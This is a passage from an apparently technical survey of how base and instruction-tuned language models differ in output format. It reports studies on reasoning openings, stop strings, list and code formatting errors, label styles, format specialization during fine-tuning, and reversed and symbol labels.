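Even when a base model attempts an answer, its first few tokens can determine what kind of text follows. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) studied this in the base model Olmo-3-7B. Their prompts had no demonstrations, so nothing in them showed whether a response should be only the answer or a worked solution.

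The researchers supplied the opening of the response and let the model continue. After a single line break and the word "Answer", it gave a short answer. After a period, a blank line and the word "Okay", it worked through the problem and often checked its steps. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the "Okay" opening gave 78% accuracy, compared with 42% when the model chose its own opening. An opening with the word "Problem" gave only 6.3%. In one response with that opening, the model restated the task and listed the steps of a solution but never calculated the answer.

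The model sometimes produced the better opening on its own. Half of its correct responses began with a period and a blank line, but only 14% of its incorrect ones did. Of the responses that began this way, 95% continued with "Okay". The "Okay" responses were longer, averaging 6,700 tokens instead of 4,800, but length alone doesn't explain the gain, since some other openings produced responses twice as long and scored below 42%. The word's position also mattered. Accuracy was around 70% when Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph, but only 23 to 30% when they inserted it in paragraphs three to six. With no insertion, accuracy in that test was 38%.

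"Okay" has no special meaning for mathematics. It opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in the model's midtraining data, and Wang and colleagues tested whether this was the cause by editing the data and repeating part of the training. When they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout, "Chicken" became an effective opening, and accuracy with it rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. (These runs used a tenth of the usual midtraining data, so their scores are lower overall.)

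Another edit is more relevant to run-ons. The training data also contained short question-and-answer documents, where many paragraphs began with the label "Question:". The researchers replaced that label with "Okay," and retrained the model. A blank line and "Okay" then made the model write a new question instead of solving the one it had, and accuracy fell to 0.2%. The same word led to a solution or to another question depending on which kind of document it had appeared in during training. If a base model writes "Order:" after a café list, it is presumably drawing on similar associations as well as the pattern in the prompt.

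These results may not carry over to every base model. The team found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, and the two models they retrained, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, had both been trained on many reasoning traces with similar first words. The tests also used no demonstrations. A few-shot prompt already shows how an answer begins, so the model's choice of opening should vary less and matter less. Without demonstrations, tuning may help partly by leading the model to choose a better opening. Reinforcement learning on the same Olmo base model raised the probability of the supplied opening from 0.14 to 0.65 and gave 75% on MATH-500, slightly less than supplying the opening did.

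### Stop strings

The usual remedy for run-ons is a stop string, a piece of text that makes the program running the model end the output. The program checks for the string after each new token and, once it appears, halts the model and discards the string. In the café example, a line break would work because every list fits on one line, and so would the word "Order:". The model still gives the end token a low probability, but the program stops it before it writes an extra order.

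A stop string only catches the run-ons that its author expected. "Order:" would end an output that continued the café pattern, but it would miss continuations like those of Baidu's faulty model, most of which began a new web page.

A stop rule can also cut off a valid answer. If a model puts a line break before its list, a program that stops at line breaks returns an empty output. The opening that worked best for Olmo-3-7B contains a blank line right after its first character. A program that stopped at blank lines would return a single period and discard the rest, including responses that would have been correct. Stopping at "Question:" would cut off a solution that restates the question before answering it. In a coding task, stopping at the second function would remove a helper function that the first one needs.

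Longer stop strings are safer for this reason. A blank line followed by "Order:" is much less likely to occur inside a valid list than either part alone. The program should also search the text rather than look for particular tokens. Olmo 3's vocabulary has a single token for a period and two line breaks, so a search for the separate blank-line token would miss a blank line encoded that way.

Stop strings also affect the measurement of format errors. If the program cuts every output at the next "Order:", an evaluator will find no run-ons of that kind, even if the model would often have produced them. To count them, the evaluator has to run the model without the stop string. Stop strings can't fix outputs that end too early, because they can only shorten an output.

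### When a tuned model goes on too long

Tuned models rarely fail to end their turn. In Cheng and colleagues' tests without demonstrations, the tuned models never reached the 4,000-token limit in ten of the twelve combinations of model and task. Their highest rate of reaching it was 0.12%, compared with 4.32% for the base models. Reinforcement learning also encourages finishing, since a response that hits the limit before its answer usually gets no reward.

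Tuned models fail by adding too much to the turn before ending it. In the café example, a tuned model might write the correct list, explain that it kept the items in the order the customer gave them, and offer to add up the prices. This extra text is still about the original request, whereas a base model's run-on usually starts a new item or document.

*NC-Bench* (Moore, An et al., 2026) gives an example from ordinary conversation. A user asks what Wittgenstein meant by "family resemblance", receives an explanation and replies "Got it." A brief acknowledgement would be suitable here, but the unsuitable reply in the example explains the idea again in other words. The explanation is accurate, but the user had already closed the subject. The benchmark gives a model the transcript up to that point, has it write the next turn, and uses a second model to classify the type of reply.

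The benchmark's results cover seven models, all tuned, so they offer no comparison with base models. The best score on the basic set was 91.11%, but that set combines nine kinds of exchange, such as repeating or correcting an answer, so the score doesn't show how often models elaborated needlessly.

The chat template can encourage this kind of reply. Cheng and colleagues sent their tuned models unfinished sentences to complete, each as a user message. Instead of finishing the sentence, the models often commented on the scene, offered to say more or asked what the user wanted. A stop string is less useful here than with a base model, because a comment can begin in many ways and may come before the answer.

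## Errors of structure before and after instruction tuning

A model can stop in the right place and still format its answer incorrectly. Both base and tuned models make such errors, but the most common kinds differ.

### Mixed lists and short lists

*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested models on 9,045 factual questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items. Simple questions need a flat numbered list, such as the Bruno Mars songs nominated for a choreography award. Complex questions also need sub-bullets under each item, such as the recipient and result of each nomination. The prompt describes both layouts and states the three-to-ten-item limit, but the model must work out which layout each question needs.

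A program splits each output into numbered items and checks them. It sorts the failures into four types: the wrong layout throughout, a mixture of the two layouts, fewer than three items, and no list at all. The table compares three base models with their tuned versions. (Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B has 35 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token.)

| Share of outputs | Gemma 4 31B, base | Gemma 4 31B, tuned | Qwen 3.5 9B, base | Qwen 3.5 9B, tuned | Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, base | Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, tuned |
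|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct format | 43.6% | 53.9% | 37.7% | 55.4% | 42.5% | 49.8% |
| Wrong layout | 23.3% | 14.4% | 20.5% | 19.8% | 23.0% | 26.0% |
| Mixed layouts | 15.6% | 0.7% | 34.0% | 11.0% | 18.6% | 3.5% |
| Too few items | 3.6% | 29.0% | 6.3% | 11.0% | 10.2% | 20.2% |
| No list | 13.9% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% |

Each output falls into exactly one row, so the error rate $e$ is the share of outputs outside the first row. It was lower for the tuned version in all three pairs. Mixed layouts became much rarer after tuning, but short lists became more common.

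The shift was largest for Gemma. Its base model failed on 56.4% of questions and its tuned model on 46.1%. Short lists rose from 3.6% of all questions (roughly 330) to 29.0% (roughly 2,620), and from about 6% of failures to 63%. The other three error types together fell by 35.7 percentage points, but the 25.4-point rise in short lists offset about 70% of that improvement.

In the larger Qwen model, the wrong layout also became slightly more common after tuning. The tuned version did much better on complex questions than on simple ones, because it often added sub-bullets where the question called for a flat list. When asked which Academy Awards the film *All Quiet on the Western Front* had won, it named all four correct awards and one wrong one. It put a bullet labelled "Category" under each award and another labelled "Sub-Element" under three of them. Both labels are placeholder names from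 the prompt's description of the nested layout. One bullet reads "Sub-Element: Germany". The output scored 0.89 for its facts and zero for its format.

Whether tuning seems to help also depends on the measure. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's main format score is the average share of correctly laid-out items in an output, with lists of fewer than three items scoring zero. The larger Qwen model's score barely changed, from 52.0 to 51.7, although its share of fully correct outputs rose by 7.3 points. The difference comes from mixed lists, which get partial credit on the first measure and none on the second. For the two Qwen base models, the gap between the measures implies that an average mixed list got about half the credit of a correct one. The share of fully correct outputs is the better guide for a program that needs a consistent layout, because it can't use a mixed list.

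The factual scores rose in all three pairs, for example from 9.1% to 16.0% for Gemma. But the program counts only facts it finds in numbered items. The 13.9% of Gemma's base outputs without a list scored zero whatever facts they contained, so part of the gain may come from layout.

### Did tuning cause the short lists?

The base models and the tuned models had different prompts. The base models saw five demonstrations, while the tuned models saw only the instructions. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran chose this deliberately, because a base model without demonstrations might fail to understand the requested format, and the test would then say little about its knowledge. They conclude that the comparison isolates the effect of training. That doesn't follow for format errors, because demonstrations affect format directly. (A matched test would give both versions both prompts.)

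The demonstrations probably helped the base models, so tuning may have improved the overall format rate by more than the difference in the table. Some of the rise in short lists, however, may come from the missing demonstrations and not from tuning. The base models were given five finished answers, which show how long a list should be, and the average answer in the dataset has 4.67 items. The tuned models had only the sentence about three to ten items.

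If the base models were allowed to run on, this would also have hidden some of their short lists and made some of their outputs count as mixed, because the program searches the whole output for numbered lines. If a model wrote two items and then invented a new question with a three-item list, the program would find five items and not count the output as too short. If the first list was flat and the invented one had sub-bullets, the output would count as mixed. Such a switch is plausible in runs on the full dataset, where the default demonstrations include both flat and nested lists.

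The program might miscount tuned outputs too. Its published pattern requires a line break before each number, so it would miss the first item of an output that opens directly with "1." A correct three-item list would then look too short, and a third of the questions have exactly three correct items. However, two of the paper's sample outputs are three-item lists that seem to open this way, and both have full format scores, so the problem is probably not widespread.

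A model may also give a short list because it is cautious. One question asked for the years in which Dua Lipa's work was nominated for a choreography award. There were four, but a sample output listed only two, both correct, and received a format score of zero. A model that lists only what it is confident about will break the three-item rule without inventing anything. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran suggest that tuning may make models more conservative in this way. In the café case, the customer's order contains every item, so a cautious model would have no reason to leave one out. These results may therefore overstate how often tuned models skip items when the prompt already contains the information.

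### Thinking before the list

The tuned models made far fewer structural errors when they wrote out some reasoning before the final answer. The share of fully correct formats rose from 53.9% to 74.9% for Gemma, from 55.4% to 85.8% for the smaller Qwen model, and from 49.8% to 90.0% for the larger one. Short lists fell to 0.3% and 0.7% of the Qwen models' outputs. For Gemma they fell from 29.0% to 11.8%, but outputs without any list rose from 2.0% to 9.5%.

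The weights were the same with and without thinking, so tuning had not removed the ability to write a list of the required length. Thinking also raised factual accuracy by about 3 to 5 points, which could account for a few of the longer lists, but the format gains were much larger. It may be easier for a model to work out which kind of list a question needs before it writes the first item.

Thinking lowered the share of fully correct formats for three commercial models, from 77.4% to 66.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 76.2% to 70.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 63.9% to 60.1% for GPT-5.4 mini. Claude and Gemini chose the wrong layout more often, and GPT-5.4 mini wrote more short lists. Without thinking, all three already had better formats than the tuned models in the table above, so they had less to gain.

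### Correct answers without the required steps

ListQA's base models learned much of the required layout from demonstrations. A small check on an older model had a different result. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. Their method changes one step of a solution and has the model continue from there, so it needs solutions with at least three separate steps. They wanted to compare the base and tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, and first checked whether the base model could produce such solutions, using 50 questions from each of three sources.

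| | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base accuracy, no demonstrations | 50% | 16% | 8% |
| Base accuracy, three demonstrations | 76% | 70% | 36% |
| Base outputs with three or more steps, no demonstrations | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Base outputs with three or more steps, three demonstrations | 0% | 0% | 22% |

Three demonstrations raised the base model's accuracy by 26 to 54 points, but only 11 of its 150 outputs had the required steps, all of them on BBH. By contrast, the tuned model in the main study solved 760 of 879 GSM8K problems (86%) with at least three steps, as well as 75% of MMLU problems and 58% of BBH problems. Jia and Mu dropped the comparison between the two versions because any difference might have come from their formats.

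Part of the base model's accuracy gain probably came from giving answers that the scoring program could find. Without demonstrations, the model scored 16% on MMLU, which is worse than guessing, so many of those outputs probably had no such answer. The demonstrations seem to have helped with this, but the layout of the reasoning stayed wrong.

It is less clear that the model ignored the layout it was shown, because the appendix on this check doesn't print the three demonstrations. If their solutions were short or in continuous prose, a model could copy them faithfully and still fail the three-step test. The sample is also small, so a result of 0 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

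### Extra code after tuning

Code is a strict test of structure because a single unnecessary line can break a program. In *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of seven coding models, four from Qwen2.5-Coder and three from DeepSeek-Coder. In infilling tasks, the model sees the code before and after a gap and writes the missing piece. In completion tasks, it sees the start of a function and a description of what the function should do, then writes the rest. Neither comparison used few-shot prompts, so the results show how tuning changes the structure of outputs but not how it changes the response to demonstrations.

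Chang and colleagues took one mid-sized pair of models from each family and sampled 50 failures per model on each of five benchmarks. Two of the researchers sorted the failures by hand. The table converts their percentages to counts. "Wrong code" covers incomplete outputs as well as code with faulty logic.

| Benchmark and model | Extra code: base → tuned | Stray prose: base → tuned | Wrong code: base → tuned |
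|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Infilling, Qwen 7B | 5 → 24 | 0 → 0 | 40 → 26 |
| HumanEval Infilling, DeepSeek 6.7B | 21 → 47 | 0 → 2 | 29 → 1 |
| ClassEval infilling, Qwen 7B | 1 → 2 | 0 → 2 | 49 → 46 |
| ClassEval infilling, DeepSeek 6.7B | 0 → 2 | 0 → 1 | 50 → 47 |
| SAFIM infilling, Qwen 7B | 11 → 11 | 0 → 3 | 39 → 35 |
| SAFIM infilling, DeepSeek 6.7B | 5 → 29 | 0 → 0 | 45 → 21 |
| ClassEval completion, Qwen 7B | 3 → 24 | 26 → 3 | 21 → 22 |
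| ClassEval completion, DeepSeek 6.7B | 17 → 49 | 23 → 1 | 10 → 0 |
| BigCodeBench completion, Qwen 7B | 0 → 3 | 2 → 0 | 48 → 47 |
| BigCodeBench completion, DeepSeek 6.7B | 8 → 11 | 0 → 0 | 42 → 39 |

The tuned Qwen model also printed a special token once on SAFIM. The published percentages for two of the Qwen samples don't add up to 100. The gap is larger for the base model on HumanEval Infilling, where the percentages cover only 45 of the 50 failures.

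Extra code took a larger share of the failures after tuning in nine of the ten comparisons and the same share in the tenth. But the number of failures also changed. On ClassEval completion, Qwen's failure rate fell from 64% to 42%. Multiplying these rates by the sampled shares suggests that extra code rose from about 4% of all outputs to 20%, while stray prose fell from 33% to 3%. So the tuned model failed less often but had a new typical error, much like the tuned Gemma model with its short lists. On HumanEval Infilling, the failure rate rose from 29% to 38%, and extra code rose by even more, from about 3% of outputs to 18%. These are rough estimates, since each share comes from only 50 cases.

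Chang and colleagues also ran automatic checks on every output, including one for lines that declare a function or class. In infilling, such lines appeared in about 1% of the DeepSeek base models' outputs and in 13% to 17% of the tuned models' outputs. A gap inside an existing function rarely needs a new function, so most of these declarations were probably unwanted. In completion, the rate rose after tuning for the two larger DeepSeek models but fell from 18.6% to 9.2% for the smallest. The check is less informative for completion because a correct solution may need a helper function.

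### Better completion and worse infilling

The tuned versions scored higher on both completion benchmarks in all seven pairs, but they scored lower on infilling in 18 of 21 comparisons. On SAFIM, which covers four programming languages, Qwen's 14-billion-parameter model fell from 62.9% to 55.3%, and the largest DeepSeek model from 64.3% to 11.0%.

In code completion, the output can be a whole function, which resembles the answers in instruction data. An infilled piece has to join the code on both sides, so it must begin mid-program and stop as soon as the gap is full. A model that has learned to write complete answers may also rewrite part of the surrounding code, which then appears twice in the program.

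The input format may also have contributed. Both versions received prompts in the infilling format used in pretraining, where special tokens mark the code before and after the gap. Instruction tuning may have included few such inputs, so some of the loss could have occurred because the tuned model had become worse at using these tokens, instead of because of a general tendency to give longer answers.

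Two of the 18 declines are doubtful. On HumanEval Infilling, DeepSeek 6.7B's reported score fell from 67.8% to 47.0% after tuning. Yet in the paper's problem-by-problem comparison, the tuned version solved 81 problems that the base version missed, while the reverse was true of only 37, which implies that tuning raised the score. The results for the smallest DeepSeek model conflict in the same way. The SAFIM declines don't have this problem and cover 17,720 tasks, so they are better evidence.

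To see when these changes appear, the researchers tuned the Qwen 7B base model on two public datasets, first one with about 75,000 examples and then one with about 110,000. They tested the model at 12 points, from 5% of the way through the first dataset to the end of the second.

| Score | Base | 5% of first dataset | All of first dataset | All of both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Infilling | 71.0 | 72.2 | 71.4 | 70.1 |
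| SAFIM infilling | 48.0 | 46.5 | 46.9 | 45.3 |
| ClassEval infilling | 79.9 | 78.4 | 78.2 | 77.1 |
| ClassEval completion | 35.9 | 50.5 | 59.3 | 59.3 |
| BigCodeBench completion | 39.7 | 38.0 | 38.2 | 27.9 |

ClassEval completion improved by almost 15 points after fewer than 4,000 examples, which are unlikely to have taught the model much about programming. The model may instead have learned to leave out stray prose, which it can learn to do quickly. In the manual sample, stray prose caused about half of the base model's failures on this benchmark. The researchers didn't sort the failures at each point measured, so they can't confirm this explanation.

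Infilling scores fell by an average of only about 2% of the base score, and they varied a lot from one measurement to the next. The SAFIM score was 50.5 after a fifth of the second dataset, 37.4 after two-fifths and 48.2 after three-fifths. Because of these swings, the run is only weak evidence of a steady decline. The fall on BigCodeBench is clearer, but the official tuned version of the same model had improved on that benchmark, from 39.7 to 46.5. The effect of tuning on completion therefore depends on the tuning data.

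Only one test in this part of the study, a set of data-science problems called DS-1000, used demonstrations. Its prompt contained three examples and an instruction to output only code. Scores stayed between 9 and 16 throughout tuning on the first dataset, jumped to 33.2 after a fifth of the second, and ended at 37.9. The study did not run this test on the base model. The jump shows that the same three examples can be much more useful after tuning on one kind of data than on another, but the scores don't show how much of the gain came from better code and how much from better formatting.

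### Do demonstrations repair wrong labels?

If tuned models make structural errors when given only instructions, adding demonstrations is an obvious remedy. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, tried this on 20 tuned models with a very simple requirement. The models had to answer multiple-choice questions with only the label of the correct option. The labels varied between letters, digits and Roman numerals, while the questions and options stayed the same. An answer counted only if it matched the required label exactly.

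On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, the models used an allowed label in the following shares of outputs.

| Label style | No demonstrations | Three demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 51.2% | 58.2% |
| Digits | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| Roman numerals | 44.1% | 56.1% |
| Average | 64.7% | 71.2% |

None of the increases was statistically significant, nor were the changes in accuracy. Many of the wrong labels were digits. Without demonstrations, for example, Llama 3.1 8B used an allowed letter in only 15% of its outputs, but either a letter or a digit in 91%. A more lenient extractor could read "3" as "C".

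Lim and Lim conclude that few-shot prompting is ineffective here, but the averages hide large differences between models. With three demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B went from 15% to 79% on letters, and Llama 3.3 70B from 16% to 71%. On Roman numerals, Llama 3.1 70B went from 11% to 83%. Other models got worse. Qwen2.5 14B fell from 97% to 80% on letters, and Qwen2.5 7B from 99% to 82% on Roman numerals. The two Phi-3 models stayed near zero on both styles. A significance test across the 20 models showed no consistent direction of change, but for several of them the demonstrations fixed most of the errors.

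The researchers compressed all the models to 4-bit weights, which may have made them less reliable. They also tested the 70-billion-parameter models on only about 600 questions each, but gains of 50 points or more are far too large to be sampling error.

Lim and Lim also tested the base versions of five of the tuned models, using the same prompts and number of demonstrations. Tuning raised average accuracy in nine of ten comparisons but narrowed the gap between label styles in only five. They infer that the preference for digits comes from pretraining and that tuning often fails to remove it.

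The comparison also helps separate knowledge from format. With three demonstrations, tuning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B by 27.0 points when the labels were letters, 16.6 points when they were Roman numerals and 0.7 points when they were digits. The questions were identical, so if tuning had mainly improved the model's knowledge, accuracy should have risen with digits too. Most of the gain on letters therefore probably came from writing the required label. Tuning can also lower accuracy in the easiest style, digits. With three demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B gained 13.6 points on letters but lost 9.2 on digits. Mistral 7B lost less than two points in each of the three styles.

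## How tuning teaches an output format and when it overrides the examples

Much of the measured gain from tuning on hundreds of tasks can come from learning output formats, as it probably did with letter labels in Lim and Lim's tests. But tuning can also make a model keep using a format, or the usual meaning of a label, even when the demonstrations show a different one.

### How much of the gain is format

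In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) tuned T5-large, a Google model with 770 million parameters, on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others. Each prompt contained a definition of the task, one or two solved examples and a new input. They altered one part of the prompt at a time to find out which parts mattered in training.

In one test, researchers reduced the task definitions to a list of allowed labels for classification tasks and removed them entirely for other tasks. Models trained and tested this way scored almost as well as models with full definitions. In another test, the researchers kept the definitions but trained models with an example whose output had the right form and the wrong content. These models did about as well as models trained on correct examples when there were up to 50 training cases per task. With 200 cases, the models trained on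 correct examples did slightly better.

These results don't show that the model could do without both sources at once. The cut-down definitions came with two correct examples, and the wrong examples came with a full definition, so the model could still learn the task from the part Kung and Peng hadn't changed. The tuned models also made some use of the examples' content, since wrong examples at test time lowered all their scores.

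On classification tasks, only 27% of the untuned model's answers were allowed labels. After tuning on one case per task, 97% were, and the score rose from 12.78% to 43%. Dividing each score by its share of allowed labels gives the accuracy among those answers, which was about 47% before tuning and 44% after, so format accounts for the whole gain. The division is approximate because the scores and shares are averages over tasks. Picking an allowed label at random scored 42.6%. With 200 cases per task, the tuned model reached 52%, so by then it had learned more than the format.

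Random guessing scores this well only because classification tasks have few labels. In the café example, a model that had learned only the layout would score close to zero, because filling it with random items and quantities would almost never produce the correct list.

Kung and Peng also used constrained decoding, which blocks every token that can't lead to an allowed label, so every output can be read as a label. They applied it to the tuned T5 and to T0, which other researchers had tuned on a different collection.

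| | Allowed labels | Score | Score with constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 100% | 42.65% | – |
| T0 | 64.61% | 34.03% | 51.31% |
| T5, tuned on ten cases per task | 96.23% | 44.29% | 47.12% |

T0 did worse than random choice without the constraint, but better than the tuned T5 with it. The original ranking depended on which model's answers matched the test's labels. Both models were tuned, so this comparison doesn't measure how much tuning improves a base model's output format, but the same method could.

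A larger model gave similar results. LLaMA-7B, a base model, scored 4.40% on the classification tasks before tuning, 59.19% after tuning with full definitions and 56.61% after tuning with cut-down ones. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned on varied instructions from outside this collection, did depend on the definitions for tasks that require longer text. Its score on those tasks fell from 44.40 to 34.80 when Kung and Peng cut down the definitions.

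### When one format becomes a habit

The tasks in Kung and Peng's collection had different sets of labels, so the model had to find the right set in the prompt. If all the training data share one format, the model can learn to produce that format whatever the prompt contains.

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, measured how quickly this happens. They fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters, on RTE, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another and accepts only "True" or "False" as answers. During training, they also tested the model on trivia questions, each with one demonstration. After 300 training steps, 90% of its answers to these questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, more than 99% of its outputs were "True" or "False" when the prompt asked for a German translation.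 The fine-tuned model also wrote "True" when a prompt with one demonstration asked it to summarize a motor-racing report.

They call this format specialization, and splitting the loss into two parts shows why it comes early. Let $F$ be the event that the output is either "True" or "False". For an input $x$ with the correct label $y$,

$$-\log p(y \mid x) = -\log p(F \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x, F).$$

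The first term depends only on the format, and the second depends on the choice between the labels. If the model initially assigns the two labels a combined probability of 1%, split evenly, the format term is about 4.6 and the choice term is about 0.7. Every training case also pushes the format term in the same direction, while the correct label varies from case to case.

Wang and colleagues confirmed that the model learns the format before the task by comparing gradients, the directions in which training changes the weights. They computed the gradient for a batch of inputs with the correct labels, then again with the labels shuffled. Shuffled labels still teach the format but contain no information about which answer is right. At the start of training, the two gradients pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity near 1. By step 400, when nearly all the outputs were "True"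 or "False", the similarity had dropped to about 0.2. The model had mostly learned the format by then and was learning the task.

Their remedy stores the format outside the model's weights, in two stages:

1. The weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only a soft prompt, a short series of vectors that sits in front of the input like extra tokens.
2. The soft prompt stays frozen and in place, and training adjusts the weights. The prompt already makes the model answer "True" or "False", so the weights have less to learn about format.

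Afterwards, the user keeps the soft prompt for inputs that need the trained format and removes it for everything else. Models trained this way did about as well on the trained task as ordinarily fine-tuned models, and lost much less of their few-shot ability on eight other tasks. Some abilities improved. In the racing example, the original mT5 gave the British Grand Prix, although the report was about the Italian one. After two-stage training on RTE, the model gave the right race, possibly because the training had taught it to check statements against a source.

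A soft prompt may not separate format from task completely. It is too small to learn most tasks fully, but it can learn some of the task along with the format. The user also has to know which format each input needs, which is easy with one trained task and harder when a model receives mixed requests.

A single demonstration is weak evidence of a format, so more might have overcome the habit. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) used four demonstrations to test checkpoints from different points in OLMo-1B's pretraining, each fine-tuned on one task. Models tuned on a classification task scored on average 61.4% lower on generation tasks, such as writing summaries, than the same checkpoints without tuning. Models tuned on a generation task did no worse on classification than before tuning. Sun and Dredze suggest that classification is a special case of generation, so a model tuned on generation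 keeps both abilities.

The difference may also come from the scoring. The classification score compared the probabilities of the labels, which can't reveal format errors. The untuned models were also at chance on these tasks, so their scores had little room to fall. The generation score depended on the text the model wrote, so any change of format could lower it.

### Using a separate format for new training

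Developers often train an already tuned model further. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained three such models on 50,000 mathematics problems whose solutions show the steps and box the final answer. They then gave the models MMLU questions with an instruction to return only the letter of an option. The share of Qwen3-4B's outputs that did not follow the instruction rose from 11.4% before the further training to 63.7% after it. More than half of its outputs now contained a boxed answer, whereas none had before. Its accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.1% when measured with an extractor that could find the letter in longer answers.

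The researchers attribute the change to many small effects that add up. For a token $y$ in a given context, let $g$ be the list with $1 - p(y)$ for that token and $-p$ for every other token in the vocabulary, where $p$ is the model's probability. Let $h$ be the model's internal representation of the context. If the model trains on a token $u$ with learning rate $\eta$, the log-probability of another token $o$, in its own context, changes by about

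$$\Delta \approx \eta\,(g_o \cdot g_u)(h_o \cdot h_u) + \cdots,$$

where the dots stand for a further term that also links different tokens. Suppose the model gives "To" a probability of 1% at the start of an MMLU answer and 40% at the start of a mathematics solution. Training on a solution that begins "To solve this" then adds $-0.01 \times 0.6 = -0.006$ to the first product. This is tiny, but thousands of solutions push the same way, and the letters gradually lose probability. For Qwen3-4B, the total probability of the four letters as the first token fell from 0.98 to 0.40.

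A common way to limit forgetting is to skip training tokens that clash strongly with the model's predictions. It helps little here because no single token does much damage. A moderate cutoff lowered the share of Qwen3-4B's outputs that ignored the instruction from 63.7% to 55.1%. The strictest cutoff lowered it to 51.5%, but the GSM8K score dropped from 89.23 to 79.45, below the model's score of 85.21 before the extra training.

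Ren and colleagues had more success when they replaced the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" around the new training data with "Problem:" and "Result:", so that the new behavior would be tied to prompts the model rarely receives in use. The table shows the share of MMLU outputs that did not follow the instruction.

| Model and MMLU prompt | Before training | After standard training | After "Problem/Result" training |
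|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, "Question/Answer" | 11.4% | 63.7% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, "Problem/Result" | 7.7% | 64.0% | 94.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, "Question/Answer" | 59.9% | 88.1% | 42.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, "Problem/Result" | 55.4% | 86.2% | 99.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, "Question/Answer" | 21.0% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, "Problem/Result" | 19.6% | 99.5% | 100.0% |

With the new labels, much of the damage in the two larger models shifted to "Problem/Result" prompts, and GSM8K scores were as high as after standard training. The smallest model gained almost nothing from them. Standard training damaged performance on both kinds of prompt about equally, so a habit learned with one set of labels can also appear with others.

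The effect was clearest when the researchers controlled a model's whole training history. They taught the base version of Llama-3.2-3B to answer MMLU questions with a letter under "Question/Answer" labels, then trained it on GSM8K. It followed the letter format in 44.8% of outputs when the GSM8K data used the same labels and in 99.5% when the data used different ones. For the instruction-tuned version, whose earlier training they couldn't control, the figures were 39.9% and 44.9%.

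The MMLU prompts contained an instruction but no demonstrations, so these results show a trained format overriding an instruction. Demonstrations might be better at keeping the model answering in letters, because they change the context in which it starts its answer, but mT5's answers to the trivia questions show that demonstrations can also fail.

### Reversed and made-up labels

Training can also determine what a label means to a model. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) tested this with classification prompts that swapped the two labels in every demonstration, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and negative ones "positive". Each prompt had 16 demonstrations per label. Answers were still scored against the original labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations perfectly would score close to zero,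 and one that ignored them would score as usual.

PaLM, a family of Google base models from 2022, scored as low as 31%, while the instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM, never scored below chance. When the researchers replaced the labels with words unrelated to the task, such as "foo" and "bar", Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM, by 9.6 percentage points for the smallest pair of models. Tuning had improved the models' ability to learn a new label from demonstrations but weakened their ability to reverse a familiar one.

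Flan-PaLM's training data can explain both effects. Many of its prompts contained demonstrations, so tuning trained the model to use them. But the labels always had their ordinary meanings, so the demonstrations never contradicted them.

Not every tuned model kept to the correct labels when the examples reversed them. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which the researchers class as instruction-tuned, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with reversed ones, while the original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. The researchers didn't treat these as a base and tuned pair, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed whether the models had the same base.

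Following reversed labels is a narrow case of in-context steerability, a model's ability to shift its outputs to match the demonstrations even when they contradict its prior. If tuning weakens this ability because labels always keep their meaning in the training data, changing the data should restore it. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained Flan-PaLM further on 22 classification datasets, using prompts without instructions. They replaced the labels in each prompt with arbitrary numbers, words or strings of characters, drawn from a set of about 30,000, so the model could learn what a label meant only from the demonstrations.

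They tested the models on 11 other datasets, with four demonstrations per label. Random guessing would give 42.4%.

| Accuracy before → after symbol tuning | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and familiar labels | 63.9 → 57.6 | 74.3 → 75.5 | 82.2 → 84.4 |
| Familiar labels only | 61.6 → 54.3 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 77.4 → 78.8 |
| Instruction only, made-up labels | 42.4 → 58.2 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 70.7 → 80.0 |
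| Neither | 44.2 → 52.8 | 50.5 → 60.3 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

Before symbol tuning, the smallest model performed at chance with made-up labels, even when an instruction explained the task. After symbol tuning, it did better in this setting than the 62B model had before symbol tuning. It also became worse with familiar labels, which Wei, Hou and colleagues suggest may be because symbol tuning had overridden some of its prior knowledge. The larger models did not get worse with familiar labels.

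Symbol tuning made the models much better at following reversed labels, even though none of its prompts contained them. The test's answer key was reversed too, so a higher score means a model followed the demonstrations more often. Scores rose by an average of 26.5 points for the 8B model, 33.7 for the 62B and 34.0 for the 540B. These gains brought the symbol-tuned models back to about the level of the original PaLM models, or slightly above it. Their average was still not significantly better than guessing, because the instruction-tuned models had started far below chance.

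### Reversed labels in smaller open models

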